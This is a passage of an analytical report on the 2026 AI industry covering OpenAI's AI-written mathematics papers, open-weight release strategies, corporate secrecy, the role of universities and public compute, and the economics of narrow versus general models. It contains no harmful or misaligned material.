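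The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but is concerned about the proofs that nobody has checked in Lean.

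Lean checks the code of a proof but not the prose that accompanies it. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes didn't match OpenAI's paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

Releasing 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts brings OpenAI credit and advertises the model behind them before it goes on sale. Mathematicians are left to do much of the checking, although OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release the start of a new era, while Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. The advisory group asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that scientists can't use,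 according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026).

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It published the model's output for the other two but kept this 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it, because they first want to be convinced that it is correct. Waiting is sensible after the withdrawals, but OpenAI has claimed the result before outsiders can check the proof for mistakes. Anthropic and Google have also reported mathematical advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), so each company has a reason to announce early.

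### Why give away the weights?

A company that releases a model's weights gives up some sales, because anyone with enough hardware can run the model without paying it. It can still gain if it sells something that becomes more valuable when more people use the model. Suppose a developer could earn $100 million by selling access to a model. If it releases the weights, it loses $80 million of that but gains $120 million in cloud business, so it comes out $40 million ahead. A company with no cloud service would have only the loss. (These amounts are invented.)

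The Chinese developer Alibaba has released the weights of many of its Qwen models, which can bring customers to its cloud, but keeps its flagship closed. Chinese companies such as Z.ai have less to gain from cloud services, but they need users, and open weights are a quick way to get them abroad. A European company that wouldn't send its records to a Chinese server may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines. The developer also needs fewer chips if its users supply their own. But turning those users into revenue is difficult, and these companies still earn much less than OpenAI and Anthropic.

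Meta became more selective about releasing its models as its business changed. When it was releasing its Llama models, Mark Zuckerberg argued that giving them away cost Meta little because it didn't make its money by selling access to models. Outside developers improved the models and built tools for them, and Meta became less dependent on rivals' technology. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, citing safety. In April 2026, Meta introduced a closed model, Muse Spark, followed in August by a smaller one with open weights, Muse Glimmer. Safety may have influenced this, but Meta had also begun spending far more on its main models and had more reason to earn money from them.

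Mistral releases some models openly and keeps others, such as Mistral Medium 3, for paying customers. The open models show programmers what the company can do, and keeping others closed gives businesses a reason to pay. OpenAI has done something similar since August 2025, when it released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. They were much less capable than its best models.

A company can release its model weights and still disclose little else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 on the Transparency Index, compared with 81 for IBM and AI21 Labs, which also released weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included all the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Without it, users can run and adapt these models but can't retrace how the developer made them.

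### How far behind are the open models?

Developers are more willing to release a model that is no longer the best, and open models lag behind closed ones by about four months on average. Mozilla takes this estimate from Epoch AI's index of general capability. It got a similar figure, 4.4 months, using data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a human. In Mozilla's analysis, this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

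Mozilla estimates a shorter doubling time for open models, 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But if their doubling time were 5 months, catching up would take nearly four years, so a small error in the estimate changes the forecast by years. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, so it has an interest in the gap being small, though it also publishes findings that don't help its case.

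The lag varies with the field and the date. On cybersecurity tests, the best open model was six to seven months behind. On the Artificial Analysis index, Mozilla found a gap of three points on 1 September 2026, and a later version of the index showed a gap of 12 points in October. Between those dates, Artificial Analysis changed its tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic also released new flagship models. The gap shrinks as open developers catch up and grows again when a closed developer releases a new model.

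### Is the secrecy for safety or for competitive advantage?

Developers usually cite both safety and competition as reasons for withholding information, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, but the two motives would lead to different choices. A developer concerned about safety would withhold what helps people do harm, and publish its failures so that others could learn from them. If it were protecting its lead, it would withhold whatever helps rivals or puts off buyers, whether or not the information is dangerous.

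| Information or access | If safety is the motive | If competition is the motive | What developers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| sources of training data | publish most of them | withhold | mostly withheld |
| energy used in training | publish | withhold, since it reveals compute | mostly withheld |
| faults in their own models | publish, after fixing urgent ones | withhold | DeepMind reportedly withheld some, OpenAI published six incidents |
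| faults in a rival's models | tell the rival, then publish | publish | DeepMind reportedly withheld some |
| prompts and failed problems in mathematics | publish | withhold | OpenAI withheld them |
| models with strong hacking skills | restrict access | sell widely | OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access |

Competition explains more of the secrecy about how developers make their models than fear of misuse does. It is hard to see how anyone could misuse a figure for energy use or a list of unsolved mathematical problems. DeepMind's six-month delay is also long enough to protect a lead, since the leading companies are often only a few months apart. A dangerous method would usually still be dangerous six months later, unless the delay gave people time to prepare defences.

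Developers also have a legal reason not to disclose their training data, separate from competition and safety. A developer that lists its sources may help copyright owners sue it, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a case brought by authors.

DeepMind held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Competition doesn't easily explain this, since publishing the research should have hurt a rival. Perhaps DeepMind feared that OpenAI would respond by publishing weaknesses in DeepMind's models. If so, both companies benefit from keeping quiet about each other's flaws.

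Safety better explains the limits on who can use the strongest models. OpenAI restricted its cybersecurity model to vetted users in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). This turned away buyers. Anthropic also restricted its Mythos models, though it was short of compute when it first limited access. Both companies described the models' abilities publicly but controlled who could use them, which is roughly what we would expect if the motive were safety.

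A developer that keeps a method secret for safety can still show it in confidence to people it trusts, such as the outside evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit. If the developer then forbids those evaluators to report findings that are embarrassing but not dangerous, safety isn't a convincing explanation for the silence.

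## What part do universities and public institutes still play?

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two graphics cards. Their result persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, and Google hired all three the next year. A university group could hardly train a leading general-purpose model today, because doing so takes far more chips than any university owns.

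### How the work moved to companies

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable AI models from 2025, using Epoch AI's records. Epoch AI calls a model notable if, for example, it advanced the state of the art or drew many citations. Its staff choose the models by hand, so the list is not a complete count, but the imbalance between companies and other developers is too large to be an accident of selection.

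| Measure | Companies | Universities | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| notable models, 2025 | 87 | 1 | 5 joint, 2 other |
| developers of the largest models, to mid-2025 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| AI publications, 2024 | 11.5% | 68.1% | 12.4% government, 4.6% non-profit |
| 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 | 6 | the largest group | mostly joint work |

The second row uses Epoch AI's list of models that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. Universities can write two thirds of the papers and build almost none of the leading systems because the papers cover all kinds of AI research, most of which has little to do with general-purpose models.

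Companies' share of the 100 most-cited papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Their research probably didn't get worse, since the leading developers now publish less about their methods and the six exclude papers that companies wrote with universities. Including those papers, Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100 in 2024.

Researchers have also moved from universities to companies. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, which found that about 70 per cent of new AI PhD graduates went straight into industry, compared with about a fifth in 2004. Other research suggests that the academics who later move to companies tend to be those with the most influential papers.

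### How large a model could a university train?

An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the kind of arithmetic developers use for training. In practice, a large run might achieve 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. A training run of C operations on N chips therefore takes

C ÷ (N × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds

The table applies this to three sizes of training run. The smallest, 10²⁴ operations, is typical of a good university model. The largest, 5 × 10²⁶, is Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. The best models of late 2026 may well have used more.

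| Machine | Chips similar to an H100 | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a well-equipped university's cluster | 300 | 96 days | 2.6 years | 132 years |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | 5 days | 53 days | 7 years |
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 | 1 day | 12 days | 20 months |
| OpenAI's research compute, end of 2025 | about 870,000 | 48 minutes | 8 hours | 17 days |

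The last row assumes that OpenAI used half its compute for research and could put all of it into one run, which it wouldn't do. Even so, the gap between a university and a national machine is about as large as the gap between a national machine and a leading company. Britain could train a model above the 10²⁵ threshold in under two months if it used Isambard-AI for nothing else.

A national supercomputer such as Isambard-AI has many users. A project that got a twentieth of it for three months could perform slightly less than 10²⁴ operations. The project would also need compute for experiments before a large training run. A university with only enough compute for the run itself would have to guess at much of what OpenAI could test.

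The funding gap is similar. The US government spent $1.5 billion on non-defence academic AI research in 2021, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent more than six times that amount on compute and infrastructure.

### Public compute

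Governments have responded by buying or borrowing computers for researchers to share. In the United States, the National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. The pilot gives researchers time on government machines and on cloud services that companies donate. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which started in late 2025, is meant to speed up scientific discovery with AI, so it may do more for physics or materials science than for research on general-purpose models.

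The EU and participating countries jointly fund supercomputers through EuroHPC, including JUPITER and the Finland-based LUMI. Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, cost about £225 million and opened fully in July 2025.

These schemes mostly suit research that needs tens or hundreds of chips. A committee that gives one team a whole machine for two months has to turn away everyone else, and the team may fail. Spreading the time over many small projects is easier to defend and may also produce more knowledge, but it means a country can own enough compute for a large general model without ever training one.

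Chesterman and Loy want universities to help run these schemes as well as use them, so that academic norms of openness influence who gets compute and what they must document. For instance, a public scheme could require users to publish their training data and failed runs, which a company selling cloud services has no reason to ask of its customers.

### What academics are rewarded for

The sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar described academic careers as a cycle in which papers bring credit, credit brings grants and posts, and these fund the next papers. Houssard points out that universities and funders still judge researchers mainly by publications and often overlook software.

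A large general model is an awkward academic project. Someone has to clean the data, repair failed training runs and answer users' questions for years, and most of that work never becomes a paper. A doctoral student usually has four or five years to publish several papers as the main author, so being the thirtieth author of a report on a large model doesn't help much. Many grants are also too short to keep a team of engineers together from one model to the next, and companies pay those engineers far more.

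A small team with little compute can do better by finding one clear result that larger groups have missed. This favours new tests, explanations of why something works and methods that need less compute. It also gives academics a reason to try unusual ideas, since they can't outdo larger groups by scaling up obvious ones.

Many academics also depend on companies for money, cloud credits or a second job. Yann LeCun, for example, was a professor at New York University throughout his years at Meta. A joint post gives a researcher access to compute and data, but the company may decide what the researcher can publish. Cloud credits create less direct pressure, because a researcher who wants a company to renew them has a reason to avoid work that would embarrass it, even if the company has never complained.

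Even academics who take no money from companies often need their models. Researchers at poorer universities rely on free versions, which a company can restrict or withdraw at any time, as Chesterman and Loy note. A study that depends on such a model may become impossible to repeat.

### Have academics adopted industry's habits?

Houssard examined about 9,250 AI papers whose authors had released their code. The papers covered computer vision, language processing, classifiers and expert systems. Academic and other public researchers wrote 79.5 per cent of them, mixed teams 15.5 per cent and companies alone 5.1 per cent.

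One comparison was of how varied each group's topics were, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of a group's work on each topic. If a group divides its work equally between two topics, its entropy, H, is 1 (using logarithms to base 2). If it does 90 per cent of its work on one of them, H falls to 0.47. Academic papers had higher entropy in every field, so they covered a wider range of topics. Papers with at least one company author also combined topics in more conventional ways.

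Academic teams also took a larger share of their preprints (papers posted online before peer review) to full publication, at 23.2 per cent, compared with 14.3 per cent for mixed teams and 4.7 per cent for companies. These rates look low, perhaps because databases often fail to link a preprint to its conference version, but that problem should affect all three groups. Companies put more work into their code. In a sample of popular projects, those with a company author had an average of about 29 main programmers, compared with about 17 for academic projects.

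Houssard concludes that academic habits largely persist. Academics still treat code as a supplement to the paper, whereas companies treat it more like a product. The exception is teams that mix academics with company researchers, which resemble companies in the topics they choose and how they publish. These teams also do best on citations and GitHub's measures of popularity, which gives academics a good reason to join them.

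This doesn't prove that company partners change what academics do. A professor who already wants to work on large language models is more likely to find a company partner than one who studies expert systems. The study also compares groups more than years, so academic practice may have moved towards industry's while a gap remained.

### Whose papers get cited?

Companies can influence academics without working with them, because academics read and build on what companies publish. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) compared about 77,000 journal and conference papers on AI published since 2012. Universities wrote about 72,000 of them without companies, companies wrote 1,500 without universities, and they wrote 3,800 together.

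Papers by companies alone averaged 83.6 citations, almost five times as many as those by universities, and joint papers averaged 70. In 2012, the three averages had been nearly equal. Färber and Tampakis found no such gap between companies and universities in electrical engineering, so a general habit among companies of publishing only their best work doesn't fully explain the difference.

A few highly cited papers explain much of the difference in average citations. Google wrote about one in seven of the company papers but received most of their citations. The company average falls to 41 without Google and to 24 without the three largest contributors, compared with 17 for universities. At five leading conferences, the median paper had five citations for both companies and universities, so a typical company paper there was no more influential than a typical university one. But a company was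 more likely to produce a paper that changed the field.

Houssard, by contrast, found that purely academic papers drew more citations than purely company ones. Houssard sampled only papers with public code and counted citations over two years, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Both found that joint papers do well.

Companies also concentrate on fewer subjects. In the data Färber and Tampakis used, company authors were much more common in computer vision, language processing and machine learning than in the theoretical foundations of AI or the study of many systems working together. If companies attract most of the attention and students choose subjects that get attention, research could become narrower even though most researchers still work at universities.

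### General models built outside companies

A few universities and public institutes still train general-purpose language models from scratch. The table shows some of their largest models from 2025. The compute figures are rough estimates based on the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Project | Organisation | Main support | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
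| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), US | founder's money, US government, Nvidia | 32 billion | about 1 × 10²⁴ |
| Marin | Stanford University and others, US | chips from Google | 32 billion | about 1 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-V2 | Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), Abu Dhabi | Abu Dhabi government | 70 billion | about 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus | ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | Swiss government | 70 billion | about 6 × 10²⁴ |

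All four used enough training compute to meet the EU's criterion for general-purpose models, but less than 10²⁵ operations. At the efficiency assumed above, training Apertus would have taken about 4.4 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $9 million, not counting staff and experiments. A leading company's model costs hundreds of millions.

Ai2, a non-profit set up by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, has probably come closest to the leading models. Stanford HAI reports that Ai2's Olmo 3 model scored 78.1 per cent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from about the same time, scored 91.3 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 94.3 per cent. Stanford HAI says Olmo's performance on several tests was comparable to that of Grok 4, a model about 90 times larger, and attributes this to careful selection of the training data.

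That is impressive for a model of Olmo's size, but "comparable" is generous, since Olmo got about two and a half times as many answers wrong as Claude. Developers can also improve a small model a great deal at competition mathematics through practice, so the result is weak evidence of Olmo's general capability. And Ai2 used companies' open models to write some of the worked solutions that Olmo learned from, so part of its skill came indirectly from companies with much more compute.

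The other projects were further behind. When Apertus came out in September 2025, it was roughly as good as Meta's Llama 3 models from the year before. Stanford's team reported that an earlier, smaller Marin model beat a Llama 3.1 model of the same size on most of the team's tests, though the Llama model was also almost a year old.

In 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit with government support, announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Chinese companies, including some whose founders had worked on Wu Dao, have since taken over the work of building the largest language models. BAAI now works more on models that handle images and video as well as text, and on tools for other developers.

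These projects are valuable mainly because of what they publish. The four in the table released their training data or the means to rebuild it, along with their code and weights. Marin also keeps a public record of its experiments, including failed ones. By contrast, developers released open-source training code for only four of the 95 notable models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI. A researcher can remove some of a fully open model's training data, retrain the model and see which abilities it loses, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with GPT-6.

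### Can universities still affect general capability?

Chesterman and Loy argue that universities cannot compete with companies at the technological frontier and shouldn't try. They want universities to judge the quality of research, keep reliable records of how people and models produced it, and act as a counterweight to private interests. They write that some academics may have felt uneasy in 2024, when two DeepMind researchers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work done inside a company.

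The prize is less clear evidence, however, because the third winner, David Baker, works at the University of Washington. DeepMind solved the problem, but it could not have done so without training its system on a public database of protein structures, which mostly academic and public laboratories had worked out over decades.

The calculations above support one of Chesterman and Loy's claims, that no university can train a model as capable as the best ones from companies. But universities could still improve those models by inventing methods that companies adopt, and the history of some widely used methods suggests that they do.

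Attention lets a model weight earlier words by how much they matter for the word it is producing. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced it for translation in 2014, working mainly at the University of Montreal. Three years later, Google researchers built the transformer almost entirely around this academic idea.

A group led by Stanford researchers introduced FlashAttention in 2022. Ordinary attention compares every token with every other, so a text of 8,192 tokens produces a table of about 67 million numbers. Chips waste time moving that table in and out of memory. FlashAttention works through it in small blocks and never stores the whole table, which gives the same result much faster. Developers soon adopted it widely, and it let them train on longer texts with the same chips.

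In 2023, Stanford researchers published direct preference optimisation, which simplified the method OpenAI had used to train its models on human preferences. OpenAI first built a separate model to predict which answers people would like, then used reinforcement learning to make the chatbot score well on those predictions. The Stanford method skips the separate model and directly makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. Meta used it for Llama 3.

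A counterexample is training models to reason at length before they answer. Academics had published related ideas, but OpenAI was the first to show, with o1 in 2024, how much a general model could gain from large-scale reinforcement learning of this kind. A university would have struggled to discover this because the gains depended on a strong model and a lot of compute.

These few cases can't show what share of progress comes from universities. They are also biased towards academic work, since outsiders can't trace methods that companies keep secret. But they suggest that universities still contribute most where an idea works on a small scale or makes existing hardware more efficient, and least where the effect appears only in very large models.

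Universities also influence developers through tests. In 2020, a group led by Berkeley researchers published MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. In 2023, Princeton researchers led the creation of SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair real software. For years, the leading developers reported their scores on such tests. A good academic test can therefore be a very cheap way to change what companies work on.

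Independent testers at universities can also correct exaggerated claims, including those made by other universities. In September 2025, MBZUAI claimed that its small reasoning model, K2 Think, matched much larger ones. Researchers at ETH Zurich replied that the model had trained on some of the test problems and that the comparison was unfair to its rivals. They could check this because MBZUAI had made enough of its work public.

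Secrecy may therefore threaten universities' influence more than their lack of chips does. The Stanford researchers could simplify preference training only because companies had published how they did it. If companies keep their newest methods to themselves, academics may spend years rediscovering them, or improve methods that the leading developers no longer use.

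## When does a narrow system make better business sense than a general one?

Most businesses can't afford to train a leading general-purpose model, but they can rent one and pay for each request. They can also build or buy a narrow model for a specific job. Which option is cheaper depends mostly on how often the business does that job and how fast the price of general models falls.

### The break-even calculation

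Suppose a narrow model costs F to build and c per task to run, while a general one costs g per task to rent. Each task then saves g − c, so the narrow model pays for itself after

F ÷ (g − c) tasks

For example, an insurer might want to sort incoming letters by topic. The figures here are invented. A narrow model has a fixed cost of $200,000 (F), and sorting a letter costs 1 cent with a general model (g) and 0.005 cents with the narrow one (c). The narrow model therefore saves 0.995 cents per letter and pays for itself after about 20 million letters. The table shows what happens when one figure changes.

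| Change | Letters needed to break even |
|---|---|
| none | 20.1 million |
| renting the general model costs half as much | 40.4 million |
| running the narrow model costs nothing | 20.0 million |
| building the narrow model costs $5,000 | 0.5 million |
| the narrow model makes one more $5 mistake per 1,000 letters | 40.4 million |
| it makes two more such mistakes per 1,000 letters | it never breaks even |

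Narrow models already cost almost nothing to run, so choosing a cheaper one saves little. A small difference in accuracy can matter more than the entire saving.

Prices also fall while the insurer is recovering its money. At a million letters a month, it breaks even in 20 months if prices stay the same, or in about 33 months if the general model's price halves every year. At half a million letters a month, it would never break even if prices keep halving, because its total savings would never reach $120,000.

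The relevant g is the price of the cheapest general model that does the job well enough, which is often much less than the price of the best one. The insurer may also underestimate c if it runs the narrow model itself. A chip leased for $2 an hour costs $17,520 a year, even if it is idle most of the time. Spread over 12 million letters a year, that is 0.15 cents per letter, about 30 times the figure above. The narrow model would still pay off, but only after about 23 million letters.

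### A firm with fifty tasks

If the insurer builds a separate model for each of fifty tasks, it spends $10 million. To recover that, it needs about 20 million uses of each model, or a billion in total.

Few firms use AI equally often for every task, though. Suppose the insurer uses AI 100 million times a year, and half of those uses are sorting letters. A narrow model for sorting letters would save almost $500,000 in its first year, more than twice what it cost. Each of the other 49 tasks comes up about a million times a year, so a narrow model for one of them would save about $10,000 a year and take roughly 20 years to pay off. The insurer should build one narrow model and rent a general one for everything else.

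Using one general model would also save staff time, since fifty narrow models need fifty sets of tests, and someone has to notice when one stops working because customers have started writing about something new.

### Drexler's system of services

If a narrow model cost only $200 to build, the insurer would break even after about 20,000 tasks and could have a model for almost everything it does.

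The engineer Drexler (2019) made a similar point as part of an argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as translating or designing a part. Many people had instead expected advanced AI to be a single system that acts on its own goals.

A collection of narrow AI services becomes general because developing AI is itself a set of tasks, which AI can gradually take over. Eventually, one of the services can develop new services. Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, told a workshop that January that "automated service development is general intelligence". A customer with an unfamiliar problem would order a system for it, so the collection as a whole could do anything a single general system could.

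Drexler's report also claims that AGI agents "offer no compelling value", because customers pay for services and a collection of narrower systems can provide them all. But a system that can develop a service for any request must itself be very general. So even if customers have reason to buy narrow products, developers still have reason to build a general system to create them.

Language models have so far fitted only part of this account. People do buy AI mostly as services, but the same model often translates, summarizes and writes computer programs. Training one model on everything was cheaper than building a separate one for each service.

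### Small models inside agents

An agent is a system that carries out a job in many steps, often using other software. An agent that books travel might read an email, search for flights, compare them and fill in a form. Developers commonly send every step to the same large model, even though most steps are simple.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by a team mostly at Nvidia, argues that using a large general model for every request an agent makes is wasteful. It proposes that a firm record these requests, remove private information, group similar ones and train a small model for each common group, leaving the rest to the large model. It roughly estimates that small models could take over between 40 and 70 per cent of the requests in three existing agents.

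*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, similarly recommends small models by default and large ones for complicated reasoning, long documents and decisions that affect safety. The saving depends on how often the large model is needed. At the insurer's prices, if one task in ten also needs the large model, the average cost per task is 0.005 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.105 cents, about a tenth of the cost of using the large model every time.

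But this works only if the firm can tell which tasks are too hard for the small model. If the small model gives a confident wrong answer, the firm won't know to use the large one. A small model can also be quite general, so these are arguments for cheaper models as much as for narrower ones.

### The decision models of October 2026

A decision model takes a description of a situation and a list of possible answers, and gives a probability for each answer. A support desk could use one to send a complaint to billing or technical staff, and have a person decide if no answer is very likely. Because the model scores the answers in one pass instead of writing text word by word, it is fast and cheap to run.

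A company called TypeSafe already sold such a model, Jev. On 1 October, the internet services company Cloudflare announced two of its own in *Introducing Clef* (2026), and Microsoft followed on 9 October with Microsoft-Decision-1.

Microsoft says Xbox researchers used its model to sort more than 10,000 player comments. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s new model helps AI agents judge their next move* (2026) reports that the results were about as good as those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, at a two-hundredth of the cost. Microsoft ran this test itself, and NDTV Profit's *Microsoft’s Decision-1 AI Model Claims 35x Faster Speed Than GPT-6 Sol* notes that nobody has independently verified the company's results.

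Even if the ratio is right, the saving was small in dollars. Microsoft charges 4.2 cents per million input tokens. If each comment took 200 tokens, including the instructions, sorting 10,000 of them would cost about 8 cents, compared with about $17 using GPT-6 Sol. A 200-fold saving matters to a company that sorts billions of comments, but not to one that sorts 10,000 once a year.

Cloudflare tested a more complete job, in which software had to read a customer's claim for a damaged product, choose between a refund and a repair, and write a reply. In one version, the general model GLM-5.3 did everything. In the other, a narrow model called Clairic extracted the facts, Clef made the decision, and GLM-5.3 only wrote the reply. Help Net Security reported the test in *Cloudflare bets you’re overpaying an LLM to read your invoices* (2026).

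| Measure | General model only | Narrow models, then the general one |
|---|---|---|
| time to extract facts and decide | 38 seconds | 0.68 seconds |
| time for the whole job | 61.7 seconds | 19.3 seconds |
| cost per million claims | $11,740 | $6,032 |

The narrow models were 56 times as fast at their part of the job, but the whole job was only about three times as fast and cost about half as much. Nearly all the remaining time was spent writing the reply. These overall gains are probably closer to what most firms can expect than Microsoft's 200-fold saving, because many business tasks include a step that needs general ability. However, they come from only one workflow, which Cloudflare chose.

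Microsoft's and Cloudflare's customers don't have to pay F themselves, because they can rent these narrow models instead of building their own. A supplier that sells the same narrow model to thousands of customers spreads its cost across them, as the developer of a general model does. A firm with fifty small tasks could then use narrow models for many of them, if the tasks are common enough for somebody to sell a suitable model.

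### Predictability, approval and private data

A firm may prefer a narrow system even if it saves no money. A decision model, for example, can only choose from the answers the firm lists, so it can't send a customer an invented refund policy. When Microsoft reworded its test questions in eight ways, the model's decisions changed only 1.3 per cent of the time on average, according to NDTV Profit.

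An answer in a predictable format can still be wrong. When Cloudflare asked Clairic for a tracking number that wasn't in an email, it correctly reported that the number was missing but also supplied the $52.10 sales tax as a fallback guess. Poorly written software could have stored that as the tracking number. Accuracy on one narrow task is also a poor guide to accuracy on another. In Cloudflare's *Changelog*, the smaller version of Clef scores 98 on questions about home appliances, compared with 83 for the larger version, but 67 on a test of sorting customers' requests by purpose, where the larger version scores 97.

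Regulators can approve a narrow system more easily, because its maker can state what it is for and test it on representative cases. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, and most do one defined job, such as marking possible bleeding on a brain scan. A chatbot that will answer any medical question is much harder to test.

Legal requirements often depend more on how a firm uses a system than on how general it is. The EU treats AI for hiring or for judging creditworthiness as high-risk even if the system does nothing else. According to Clubic's *L’étrange paradoxe*, Microsoft advises against using its decision model alone to decide loan or job applications, and the model's output doesn't include reasons for its decisions.

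Private data is another common reason to avoid rented models. A hospital or bank can run a small model on its own computers and never send records to a supplier. If it has enough chips, it can do the same with a general model that has open weights, so privacy alone doesn't require a narrow model.

### Why general models often win anyway

Training a model on one kind of material can make it better at handling another. In 2024, researchers at the Canadian developer Cohere trained otherwise similar models with and without computer code in their training data. Including code improved reasoning about ordinary text by up to 8.2 per cent. A firm that trains a model only on its own field gives up gains of this kind and can't easily predict which ones it will miss.

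A general model also spreads its cost over more customers. The developer can add a use without much new research, and buyers can try the model on a new task the same afternoon. This flexibility matters most when a firm doesn't yet know what it needs. Paying a general model's high price per task for six months is better than spending $200,000 on a narrow model for work that managers then drop.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that programs built on human knowledge of a subject do well at first but later lose to simpler methods that can use much more computation. His examples included chess, Go and speech recognition. The essay is about methods, not the range of tasks a system can do, though it is often cited against narrow AI. The program that beat the best Go players learned by general methods and could play nothing else. Sutton's argument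 counts against hand-written rules for sorting insurance letters, but not against a small neural network that learns to sort them.

### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, announced its own language model, BloombergGPT, in March 2023. The model had about 50 billion parameters, and roughly half of its training data came from the company's archive of financial documents. Training took about 1.3 million chip-hours, which would cost $2.6 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

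OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. Later that year, researchers from Queen's University in Canada and the bank JPMorgan compared GPT-4 with Bloomberg's model on financial tasks, using the results Bloomberg had published. They also included older, much smaller models that other researchers had trained for each task. The scores are out of 100.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
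|---|---|---|---|
| answering questions about company reports | 43 | 76 | 69 |
| classifying headlines about gold | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| finding names of people and companies | 61 | 57 | 83 |

GPT-4 did far better on the questions, which required several steps of arithmetic. Bloomberg's archive didn't make up for its model's weaker general reasoning. The comparison was uneven because GPT-4 probably took around 90 times as much computation to train, so the result doesn't prove that specialising is a mistake, though people often cite it as proof. It does show that a much larger general model can beat a smaller specialised one, and that a company can't count on its private data to prevent this.

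The last column is just as important for a business. On the two simple tasks, a small single-task model easily beat both large ones. BloombergGPT was too broad to be cheap and accurate at one task, and too small to match GPT-4 on harder ones.

### Newer comparisons in medicine, law and coding

In late 2025, two studies from researchers at New York University's hospital system reached opposite conclusions about whether narrow or general AI works better in medicine. Vishwanath and colleagues, in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, gave 1,000 test items to two AI products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, and to three general models. The general models did better, and GPT-5 did best. Some items came from a test OpenAI designed, which may have helped GPT-5 a little.

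Jiang and colleagues, in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, tested how well models make predictions that a hospital needs, such as whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days or an insurer will refuse a claim. They trained a billion-parameter model partly on the hospital's own records, then trained it further for these tasks. It beat general models up to 70 times its size that had also been trained further for the tasks.

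A narrow model probably has a better chance against a general one when a firm has useful data that no general developer can get, and a task that stays the same long enough for a model to learn it. General models are trained on medical textbooks and papers, for example, but not on the records that show one hospital's readmission pattern.

In law, specialised products have had trouble staying ahead. The legal AI company Harvey reported in May 2025 that, on its own test of legal work, seven general models now beat the specialised system it had tested less than a year before. Harvey began offering models from Anthropic and Google alongside OpenAI's. It could still sell its connections to law firms' documents and its knowledge of how lawyers work, but it had less reason to rely on a specialised model.

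The case for a narrow system is more mixed in coding. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes software for programmers, released a coding model called Composer 2. By Cursor's account, the model did slightly better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a test of command-line work and clearly worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, while costing about a tenth as much per token as Opus. Many programmers might accept weaker performance at that price. But better models have since replaced both competitors, so a specialised developer has to keep improving its product to stop the gap from growing.

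### Narrow products made from general models

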